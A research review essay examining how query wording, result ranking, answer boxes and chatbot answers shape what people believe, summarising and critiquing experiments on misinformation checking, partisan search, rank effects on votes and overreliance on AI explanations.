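
### When people use their own queries

Assigning people opposite queries shows how much wording can matter, but most people in the first study wrote neutral queries, and the one-sided queries matched their writers' beliefs only loosely. The fourth study better shows how much the effect matters in practice, because it tracked people's prior beliefs, the queries they wrote, and their final answers. All 751 participants rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote a query. About half then searched with their own query, and the rest had to use "caffeine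 health benefits and risks".

Each extra point of prior belief was associated with an extra 0.64 points of final belief among people who used their own queries, and 0.55 points among those who used the broad query. The broad query therefore reduced the weight of prior belief by only about a seventh. A separate analysis in the paper implies an even smaller effect, with the direction of the query accounting for 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%.

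The statistics for this comparison are also somewhat inconsistent. The two printed slopes differ by 0.09, but the paper reports a difference of 0.14 with a P value of 0.029. Based on those slopes and their t values, a difference of 0.09 would not be statistically significant. Whichever number is right, prior beliefs kept most of their influence when everyone searched with the same balanced words, so narrow queries can explain only a small part of why beliefs survive a search, at least for caffeine. Some of the remaining influence may be reasonable under Bayes's rule.

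### Searching to check a news story

People also search to check whether something they have just read is true. Pasting the headline into Google is an extreme positive test, because it searches for pages that repeat the claim.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021. They took the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality American news sites and asked participants whether each article's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer. In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly chose which participants would search online before answering. In the other three, all participants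 answered, searched and then answered again.

| Experiment | Design | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers against non-searchers, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3 | The same articles as in 2, months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
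| 4 | Before and after searching, articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers against non-searchers, with a record of their Google results | +10.7 points | +15 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment, even months after publication, when fact-checks should have been easier to find. In the first experiment, it increased how often people judged false articles to be true by about a fifth, from roughly 30% of judgements. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to "false".

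But searching also raised belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sites. In the two experiments that compared searchers with non-searchers, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so searching slightly improved people's ability to tell them apart. In the three before-and-after experiments, belief in false articles rose more. Those three had no group that answered twice without searching, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking, which does the most harm to those who mainly check dubious stories.

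The size of the effect is also less certain than the table suggests, because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. Aslett and colleagues retested four of the effects using only articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their verdict. All four effects pointed the same way as before, but two were no longer significant.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and the top ten results. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Searchers whose results included many unreliable sites were more likely than non-searchers to believe the false article, but searchers who saw only very reliable sites were not. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, so the two groups of searchers may have differed in other ways.

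The wording of the query strongly affected the results. About 9% of queries consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article, which naturally matches its own headline, the figures were 57% and 18%. One false story was about an "engineered famine". No query that contained "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with the full phrase did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searches for it led back to the people who had invented the story.

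However, copied headlines account for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site, because they were rare. They made up 9% of all queries, and 77% of them returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest. There is also little sign that people were looking for results that favoured their own side. Those whose politics matched the false article were slightly more likely to see unreliable results, but the difference could have been chance (P = 0.08). People with poorer digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, and for most of them this was probably a clumsy search rather than an attempt to find agreement.

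### Do opposing groups get different results?

If people on each side of a dispute use different words, the same search engine may show them different pages. Leung and Urminsky report that in the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won" (r = 0.53 across the states and Washington, D.C.). But state averages can't show who made each search, and a Biden voter might well have searched for "Trump won" after hearing someone claim it.

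In *Searching for Affirmation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2025) studied 227 undergraduates at one university in June 2022, when the US Supreme Court was overturning the national right to abortion. The students rated their attitudes to abortion, then wrote search queries in response to eight imagined social media posts. One post was about a doctor who had lost their licence for performing an abortion, and two were about cooking chicken, as a comparison. For four of the posts, the students also ran the search and copied out the results. These details come from an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024).

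Students who opposed abortion rights and students who supported them used different words in their search queries, although the queries were similar in meaning and style. The two groups' results differed at least 16% more than those of randomly formed groups. There was no difference on the chicken question. Opponents of abortion rights were more likely to see right-leaning sources and supporters to see left-leaning ones. When the researchers ran the same queries on profiles with no search history, the effect of the wording shrank but did not disappear.

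Most of these queries did not presume an answer. When the researchers scored each query by how close its words were to "pro-life" or "pro-choice", they found no significant link between the score and the student's attitude. So people can apparently get results that lean their way without asking a leading question. Habib and colleagues suggest that Google learns which pages appeal to people who use certain words, but they did not test this or measure whether the results changed anyone's mind. Nearly all the students were aged 18 to 20.

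Other researchers have found less divergence. Trielli and Diakopoulos studied searches about candidates in the 2018 US elections. According to *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), they found that people with different politics used different queries but Google returned highly similar results, which they called a "mainstreaming effect". The two findings may be compatible, because lists of results can share most of their links and still differ more than chance would predict. Google may also treat searches about candidates, whom every large news outlet covers, differently from searches about a clinic rumour.

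### What people open and read

Researchers can look for selective exposure directly by counting clicks on search results. In the clearest test, the list has equal numbers of pages on each side of an issue, so any imbalance in the clicks must come from the searcher or from the order of the results.

Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, tested this on 1,321 people who already had an opinion on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networking sites. Some of them saw a page with five results on each side of the issue, well mixed. On their first search, exactly half of their clicks went to results that agreed with them. They spent as long on those results as on the others, and rated them no more useful or credible.

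A preference for agreeing results did show up when the researchers changed the order. With agreeing results at the top, 65% of clicks went to them. If only position mattered, they would have got 35% when the opposing results were at the top. They got 48%, because people clicked more results (5.3 on average instead of 3.8) and went further down the list. Averaged across the two orders, agreeing results got about 56% of clicks, around six points more than an even split. Wang and Liu made everyone click at least three results, which probably hid some of the selectivity of people who would otherwise have stopped after one.

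In *Navigating the Thin Line* (Cau and Tintarev, 2024), 257 people with strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms could click on as many or as few search results as they liked. When the results were fairly balanced, participants' clicks were too, with a slight lean towards pages they agreed with. When the researchers put opposing pages at the top of the list, participants mostly clicked on those and did not hunt through the list for pages that agreed with them.

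About a fifth of the participants (49 people) clicked on nothing, and 65% of those had seen a stacked list. Cau and Tintarev suggest that opposing results may have put them off, which would be selective exposure that counting clicks can't detect. But participants could collect their payment after only a minute on the search page, so some may just have wanted to finish.

In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, Suzuki and Yamamoto (2021) looked at whether some people are more selective than others. They asked 275 people in Japan whether genetically modified food was safe, and showed those with an opinion a short text and video to strengthen it. Undecided participants saw material from both sides. Everyone then searched a list of 30 results that alternated between pages with "safe" and pages with "dangerous" in the title or summary.

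On average, the people who thought the food was dangerous opened 2.8 of the "dangerous" results and 3.0 of the "safe" ones, almost the same as undecided people. They also didn't differ from the undecided group in how many pages they opened, the longest time they spent on a page or how much their beliefs changed. The 31 people who thought the food was safe showed no detectable bias on any measure, though a bias could easily go undetected in a group that small.

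The exception was people who believed the food was dangerous and rated their ability to find health information as poor. They spent less time on the list, kept to the top results and opened fewer "safe" pages than comparable undecided people. Those who rated their ability highly did the opposite, and opened more pages that disagreed with them. This pattern is plausible, but it emerged from many comparisons on a single topic. Many of the "safe" pages came from public bodies such as the health ministry, so careful readers may have chosen them for their authority.

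Other experiments have found a clearer preference. Wang and Liu cite a 2015 study by Knobloch-Westerwick and colleagues, which found that people searching online before an election preferred highly credible sources and messages that agreed with their attitudes. They also cite work by Pothirattanachaikul and colleagues, whose participants were more likely to click on results that confirmed their beliefs. Suzuki and Yamamoto note, however, that those participants spent longer on the task when they met pages that contradicted them. Reading time is hard to interpret because a long visit to an opposing page could mean that the reader is considering it fairly or looking for its flaws.

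These studies may disagree partly because their topics differ. Few people have much to lose if they are wrong about school uniforms, whereas many feel they belong to a side in an election.

Skipping an opposing page is not always a mistake, either. Suppose a page's evidence against a remedy has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who is 90% sure the remedy works would drop to 75% and still answer "yes", so they lose little by skipping the page if they only need a yes or no. A reader who is 60% sure would drop to 33% and change their answer. Selective reading therefore does the most harm to people who are unsure or should be. White and Horvitz's participants were much more confident than their accuracy justified, so many people who feel safe skipping the other side should probably be less sure.

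### Clicks outside the laboratory

People paid to read about an assigned topic may behave differently from people following the news for themselves. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded ordinary searching during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Several hundred volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw, and the researchers matched these results with records of the links the volunteers followed and the other sites they visited.

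Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared its links) to 1 (only Republicans did). The researchers compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
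| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

If people had chosen at random from the results they saw, the first two rows should have been about the same. The gap grew by 0.04 to 0.06 when they clicked, so people did favour their own side, but only slightly on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2020 gap in what people saw was about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and the gap in what they followed was about the distance between Newsmax and InfoWars, two sites on the right.

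The gap was widest for overall browsing, which includes sites people visit without searching. Differences in queries and in characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in the search results people saw. Strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning links than independents did after Robertson and colleagues accounted for the wording of queries. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in the links they followed, although they read more left-leaning news in their overall browsing.

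The scores describe whole websites, so they can't show whether a particular article agreed with the person who opened it. Someone who clicks on Fox News out of habit leaves the same record as someone who clicks on it to avoid an argument they dislike. The volunteers had agreed to let researchers watch their browsing on desktop computers. They may have been more careful, or more interested in politics, than most people who search for news on a phone.

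## How far does the order of results sway people?

The higher a page appears in search results, the more likely people are to open it, whichever side of an issue it takes. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 32.5% went to the first result, 17.6% to the second and 8.5% to anything beyond the first page. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cite these figures in a 2015 paper on search rankings and elections, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate.

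Lower-ranked pages would get fewer clicks even if searchers were unbiased, because search engines try to put the best pages first. Researchers therefore have to reorder the results to measure the effect of position itself.

### Why the top result gets the clicks

People may favor higher-ranked results because they trust the search engine to have put the best page first. They may also satisfice, clicking the first result that looks good enough, or want to save the effort of scrolling. Or there may be a primacy effect, where what people see first influences them more.

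The evidence that effort matters comes from what people do where a screen or page ends. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked the eyes of 29 students using Google. Attention dropped after the sixth or seventh result, where students usually had to scroll, then stayed fairly level to the bottom of the page. In the 300 million clicks, the last result on the first page got 140% more clicks than the first result on the second. But a log study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Azzopardi, found the opposite at this page break, where effort should matter most. The eleventh link, at the top of the second page, got more clicks than the ninth or tenth, which Wu and colleagues attributed to primacy and recency.

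The best-known evidence that people trust the ranking is a 2007 experiment by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, reported in *In Google we trust*. Students searched with Google's normal results, with the top two swapped, or with the whole page reversed. They strongly favoured higher links, even when the summaries of those links were less relevant. Joachims and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give click counts for what appears to be the same experiment. They recruited 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. Outside judges rated the relevance of each summary. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the results pages on which a student clicked only one of the top two links.

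| More relevant summary, according to the judges | Clicked only the first link | Clicked only the second link |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

In a study by Joachims and colleagues, students chose the first link five times as often as the second when the summaries were equally relevant. Even when the second was better, they chose the first more often. The researchers attributed this to trust in Google, but satisficing, or taking the first acceptable result, could produce much the same pattern. Among the 29 students who saw normal results, those who clicked the first link had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. The rest of the time, they apparently clicked without comparing the two.

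Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, asked 30 science undergraduates in Dublin to answer 16 computing questions, such as who invented Java. The students thought they were using Google, but half the lists were in reverse order. Google's top-ranked result got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. The tenth-ranked result got 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. That 41% is a little over halfway between the 2% it would have got if only relevance mattered and the 70% it would have got if only position mattered.

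Keane and colleagues think satisficing explains this partial bias better than trust does, since some students searched all the way down the list for a good result. They also cite an experiment by O'Brien and Keane that trust in a search engine can't easily explain, because people favoured the top items even in plain text lists.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski's replication with 25 students in Germany, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that people were harder to mislead than in the original study. Google's first result got about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% in second place and 50% at the bottom of a reversed list. Position influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Finding the good result took more effort when the list was reversed, with students spending an average of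 37.6 seconds on the page, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one.

The title's suggestion that trust has declined is hard to test with a sample like this. Most of the students were taking library and information courses, and they rated the relevance of each result after making their choices, so they may have rated the results they had clicked more generously. The tasks also differed from those in Dublin. Half involved finding a particular web page, such as a zoo's homepage, which is easy to recognise anywhere in a list. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low on the list, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular site.

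### When it makes sense to trust the ranking

According to Azzopardi, Pan and colleagues defend clicking the top result as a sensible shortcut. Keane and colleagues found support for this when they shuffled some of their search results and asked 14 other students to rank them. The students' average rankings closely matched Google's (r² = 0.91). People who clicked the top result of an unaltered list therefore usually got the page they would have picked after reading everything.

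A sensible searcher may click the first result when the second looks better. Suppose the first result has been the more useful of the two 80% of the time, so the odds in its favour are 4:1. The searcher glances at both summaries and prefers the second, which is three times as likely to happen when the second really is better as when the first is. The odds fall to 4:3, so the first result is still the better bet. If the first result had been more useful only 60% of the time, the odds would fall from 3:2 to 1:2, and the searcher should choose the second.

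Some of the 15 clicks on the less relevant first link could reflect this kind of reasoning. The students didn't know anyone had tampered with the order, so their past experience of Google was still their best guide.

Trusting a ranking is unreasonable when rank doesn't reflect the quality the searcher needs. A page can match a query perfectly and still be wrong. In *Credibility in Web Search Engines* (2012), Lewandowski warns that a high rank does not guarantee a credible page, and Schultheiß and colleagues cite him as finding that search engines measure credibility mainly by popularity. The top Bing result was correct for only about a third of White and Horvitz's medical questions, so people who relied on it to judge a treatment would usually have been misled.

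Advertisers can also pay for a high position in search results. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, describe the case of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer. He found a hospital offering an experimental treatment through the search engine Baidu, apparently from an advertisement among the results. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on the treatment, but it did not help, and he died in 2016. The Chinese government then required search engines to label advertisements clearly.

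### Can rankings change votes?

Epstein and Robertson's 2015 experiments tested whether the order of results can change opinions as well as clicks. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. It showed everyone the same 30 real web pages, six on each of five screens. One group's list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard and ended with those most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw a list that favoured neither.

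In the first experiment, 31 of the 68 people shown biased lists initially preferred the candidate their list favoured, and 46 did after searching. Epstein and Robertson divided the gain of 15 by the original 31 and reported a "vote manipulation power" of 48.4%. The gain was 22% of everyone who saw a biased list.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the bias less obvious by swapping the fourth result with one favouring the other candidate. The vote manipulation power was 63.3%, and 85% of participants showed no awareness of the bias, compared with 75% in the first experiment. The groups were too small to conclude much from the increase in either figure, but one opposing page among the first six clearly didn't cancel the effect.

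In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig argues that these percentages exaggerate the effect. The 2015 paper wrongly describes vote manipulation power as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Suppose 100 undecided voters are split 50 to 50, and a biased ranking moves ten of them to one candidate. That candidate's support rises by 20%, from 50 voters to 60, but only 10% of the voters changed their minds.

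The figure does work as an estimate of the winning margin, because the candidate now leads by 60 to 40. Epstein and Robertson used it for this purpose in a formula:

largest margin a ranking could overturn = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the vote manipulation power is 20%, search rankings could swing a margin of 1.6% of the vote. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* points out that this estimate assumes the effect is equally strong on every undecided voter, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates.

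Zweig also criticises the researchers for making little use of their control groups. The second study, with more than 2,000 people online, shows why control groups matter. The list favouring one candidate raised her support by 25 percentage points, while the list favouring her opponent raised his by 13. But she also gained 6 points among people who saw the balanced list, perhaps because the pages made her look like the better candidate. Compared with that group, each biased list shifted support by about 19 points toward the candidate it favoured.

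These results may not apply to real voters, because the participants were judging foreign politicians in an election that was already over. On average, they rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10. As Azzopardi notes, they had no vote or stake in the outcome and could consult only the mock results. The pages they opened were most of what they knew about the candidates, so it isn't surprising that those pages influenced them.

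The fifth experiment came closer to a real decision, testing 2,150 voters in India just before the final votes of the 2014 national election. They chose among three real candidates, and the biased lists raised support for the favoured candidate by between 2% and 4% of each group, a vote manipulation power of 10.6%. No group saw a balanced list, so some of that increase could be ordinary drift. Zweig traces the widely quoted figure of 20% to a recalculation that left out people who had turned against the favoured candidate. The higher figure of 80% came from one of many demographic subgroups, where chance alone can produce extreme results.

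### Later tests of the effect

Epstein's group has since reported similar effects on other subjects. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views on the topic they were given. The proportional increase in support for the favoured view was 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The data on the first two topics date from March 2016. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports a 51.5% increase from changing the order of YouTube videos about two Australian candidates.

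Converting some of these figures into shares of participants makes the experiments easier to compare.

| Experiment | Reported increase in support | Net gain as a share of people who saw a biased list |
|---|---|---|
| Australian election, first San Diego experiment | 48.4% | 22% |
| Australian election, second San Diego experiment | 63.3% | 28% |
| Indian election, Indian voters | 10.6% | 3.6% |
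| Artificial intelligence, people without strong views | 25.0% | 13% |

The effect was smallest among people with the most reason to have an opinion already. In the artificial intelligence experiment, 38% of people shown biased lists noticed the bias, but noticing it may not protect them. Epstein and Li say that in the large online study of 2015, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted further than everyone else. Those people may have read more of the one-sided pages, which would reveal the bias and strengthen its effect.

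None of these experiments recorded actual votes. Search logs can show what people open, but not whether a ranking changed anyone's mind. Robertson's later field study of Google results during two US elections compared partisans with one another, so it couldn't have detected a bias that affected everyone's results equally.

Much of the shift in these experiments probably happened because the ranking determined which pages people saw. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but participants spent most of their time on the first screen of results, so those with the pro-Gillard list would have read mainly pages that favoured Gillard. The experiments therefore don't show that people give more weight to what they read first.

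### Position or the number of pages on each side?

Pogacar and colleagues varied both the mix of search results and the position of the first correct one. They asked 60 Canadian university students whether each of ten medical treatments helped, did not help or had inconclusive evidence. Cochrane reviews had found that five helped and five didn't, so "inconclusive" was always wrong. For eight of the treatments, students saw ten results, either eight or two of which were correct. The first correct result was in first or third place, and the others were in random order. For the other two treatments, they answered without seeing any results.

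| Search results | First correct result | Right answers | Answers opposite to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten wrong | Third | 23% | 41% |
| Eight of ten wrong | First | 23% | 35% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten correct | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Eight of ten correct | First | 70% | 6% |

Accuracy depended far more on whether most results were correct than on where the first correct result appeared. It rose from 23% with mostly wrong results to 65% with mostly correct ones. Moving the first correct result from third to first place raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, and the gain came entirely from lists that were mostly correct. The effect of position could have been due to chance, both for right answers (P = 0.16) and for answers opposite to the truth (P = 0.06).

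This was a mild test of position, because the researchers moved the first correct result by only two places while changing the mix by six results out of ten. With 120 answers in each row of the table, they could easily have missed a modest effect. An earlier experiment by White, which Pogacar and colleagues describe, ordered results much more strongly, placing every page on the dominant side above every page on the other. Participants answered 74.9% of questions correctly when the answer was "yes" and the list favoured it, and up to 63.1% when the answer was "no" and the list favoured that. But White's lists also had more pages on the dominant side, so these figures don't isolate the effect of position.

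Knowing about a treatment gave students some protection against wrong search results. When most of the results were wrong, students who knew a lot about the treatment were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But even the knowledgeable students did no better than people who saw no results.

The cinnamon question was the most extreme case. Six of the 12 students who saw no results correctly said that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes. None of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did, and even with mostly correct results only nine of 24 got it right. A preference for good news may be part of the reason, since students tended to favour "helpful" across the ten treatments. The materials may also have contributed, because the researchers couldn't find eight pages saying that some of the treatments didn't work, so they used pages about side effects or possible harm instead. A reader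 could accept everything on such a page and still think that the treatment helps.

It is hard to say how much of this was the students' error. Eight pages in agreement would be strong evidence if their writers had worked independently, but health websites often repeat one another, and eight copies of a claim are no stronger evidence than one. The students who gave right answers had opened slightly more results than those who gave answers opposite to the truth (3.7 against 3.0 clicks), but that may be because they were more careful.

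### Does the first page or the last count most?

Studies disagree about which result most influences people's final answers. Azzopardi cites two health studies, one of them Lau and Coiera's, in which the first result had the most influence, and another in which the last did. He suggests that primacy may dominate when people look at only a few results and recency when they look at many.

Memory and attention could explain such a change. Suppose a reader moves 30% of the way towards the view of each new page. After five pages, the last will account for 30% of the reader's opinion and the first for only about 7%. But if the reader gets tired and skims the later pages, the first could easily count most. Under Bayes's rule, pages that give independent evidence of equal strength should count equally, whatever their order.

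Some of the disagreement may come from people choosing what to read and when to stop. Someone who searches until a page convinces them will always end on a page that agrees with their answer. This would look like recency to a researcher, even if the order had no effect on how the person weighed the evidence. Similarly, someone who starts with a page that matches their prior belief and keeps that belief will appear to show primacy.

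The result at the top of a list isn't always the first one a person opens, and people who open it don't always read it properly. A study could avoid these problems by making everyone read every page in a random order, but it would tell us less about ordinary searches, in which people skip most of the list.

### Highlighted answers

Long before AI summaries, search engines began showing short answers in a box above the links, often with a passage taken from a single page. Bink and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that these answers made searchers more satisfied and took a disproportionate share of their attention, but discouraged them from exploring the other results. This suits someone looking up the height of a mountain, but someone with a disputed medical question may see only one side.

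*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* applied the election method to these boxes. The first of its three experiments tested whether a box favouring one candidate would add to the influence of search results with the same bias, and whether it would change how many results people clicked and how long they searched. The third used a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which gives a spoken answer without a list of links to compare it with. The paper's subtitle calls the effect "a powerful new form of influence", but the participants were again undecided voters in a simulated search, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people who already have a preference.

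A box can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim and reads a box with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its favour should become 75% sure. If they then open the page it quotes and find the same evidence, they should stay at 75%. Counting it again as independent support would take them to 90%.

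## Are chatbot answers judged less critically than lists of results?

An answer box above a list of links usually quotes one page and leaves the other links in view. A chatbot combines material from several pages, or from its training data, into one reply, so the user no longer chooses what to read. Many experiments show that people accept wrong AI answers, but there is much less evidence on whether they would have caught the same mistakes in a list of search results.

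### What one written answer leaves out

Suppose someone asks whether cinnamon helps diabetes and gets ten links. Six of the summaries are positive, two are negative and two are vague. One of the negative ones comes from a national health service, and one of the positive ones comes from a shop that sells cinnamon capsules. The searcher can see all this without opening a page. A chatbot working from the same ten pages might write that cinnamon "may modestly improve blood sugar, although more research is needed". That could be a better summary than the searcher would have produced, but it leaves out how the sources were split and which deserved more trust.

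*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off between lists of links and language model answers. A list of links leads straight to the sources, shows where they agree or disagree, and gives hints about their reliability, such as the publisher's name. A language model can handle a complicated question, combine details from several pages and take the user's earlier questions into account. But its links, if it gives any, often look like footnotes, and its answer may not match the sources it cites.

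A chatbot's writing also gives readers fewer clues about whether an answer is right. Poor spelling or advertisements may put people off a badly made web page, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Bink and colleagues cite an experiment by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who could use both chat and search often trusted the chat too much because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

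### Checking facts with an explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 paid participants to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people with statements about facts on Wikipedia. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a third instead saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, mid-2023 version) with access to the same passages. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

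People who read the explanations were right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minute per claim. Those who read the passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes. With no help, people were right 59% of the time. These averages combine very different results for the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly (78% of them) and for the rest.

| What people saw | Right answers when ChatGPT was right | Right answers when ChatGPT was wrong |
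|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were harder for everyone, so the fairest comparison is with the people who read passages about the same claims. People who read a wrong explanation instead were about 19 percentage points less accurate. Those who read both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and made up part of the difference, but the improvement could have been chance. With 16 people in each group, the study could detect only large differences.

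Si and colleagues call this overreliance, and readers did accept about 65% of the wrong explanations. But copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored 78%, slightly better than the readers did. Out of 100 claims, readers rejected roughly 10 of ChatGPT's 78 correct verdicts and 8 of its 22 wrong ones, so when a reader disagreed with ChatGPT, ChatGPT was slightly more likely to be right. Readers needed a better way to tell good explanations from bad ones, because general suspicion would have lowered their scores.

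The participants' accounts suggest why they found this difficult. Many said that they knew nothing about the topic, or that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages. When they did catch a mistake, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then stated that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

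People who read only explanations were less confident than those who read passages, whether they were right or wrong. This result goes against the idea that fluent answers make people too sure of themselves.

### Choosing a car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people played the owner of a delivery business and chose between two cars five times. The better car had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links. They ran the experiment in spring 2023, so it tested an early and limited kind of AI search.

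For the first four pairs, people using the AI tool were right 95% of the time and people using the search engine 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group took about half as long (1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4) and enjoyed the task more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

The researchers picked the fifth pair of cars because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up, although the task asked for the figure with the seats down. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI tool. Everyone in the AI group who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and nobody asked again about the figure, although it was suspiciously small for such a large vehicle. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

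A second experiment, with 120 people, suggests that the AI users didn't notice anything odd. Among those who saw plain answers, 19 asked for the whole comparison at once in both an easy task, where the answer was right, and a hard one, where it was wrong. In each task, only 2 of these 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question.

This is good evidence that people accept a chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they are more critical of search results. The search group had no need to be critical, because the search engine often led them to comparison pages with the correct figures. The AI group also had no links to check. Si's experiment has a similar weakness, since the Wikipedia passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims and did not contain the errors in ChatGPT's explanations.

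Lists of links can mislead people too. In Pogacar's experiment, students did worse when eight of the ten results were wrong than when they saw no results. A direct test would put the same mistake in a list of links and in a chatbot answer, to see whether eight wrong links do more or less harm than one wrong paragraph that summarises them.

### Do people ask chatbots more one-sided questions?

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, came closer to a direct test by giving both kinds of system the same material. They collected 47 documents on three controversial American policies, with about equal numbers for and against each: universal health care, federal funding for "sanctuary cities" and the cancellation of student debt. They then randomly assigned 115 people to an ordinary search page, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with references. Everyone made at least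 three queries and wrote a short essay.

The researchers classified each query as supporting the person's existing view, opposing it, or neutral. They then subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of supporting ones.

| Measure | Search page | Chatbot | Chatbot with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing minus opposing queries | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Movement towards the person's existing view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
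| Agreeing minus opposing sentences in the essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with a new article on the person's own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Extra trust in that article (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

People asked the chatbots more one-sided questions, but the difference was roughly half a query per person, out of about three and a half queries each. The difference may come from the way people write to a chatbot. Someone can type "student loan debt" into a search box without taking a side, but can hardly write a full sentence on the subject without expressing a point of view.

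The slanted questions had no visible effect on people's attitudes or essays. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was because their chatbots gave balanced answers whatever the question. An ordinary chatbot may not be as balanced, and ChatGPT's replies to one-sided questions did shift beliefs in Leung and Urminsky's study.

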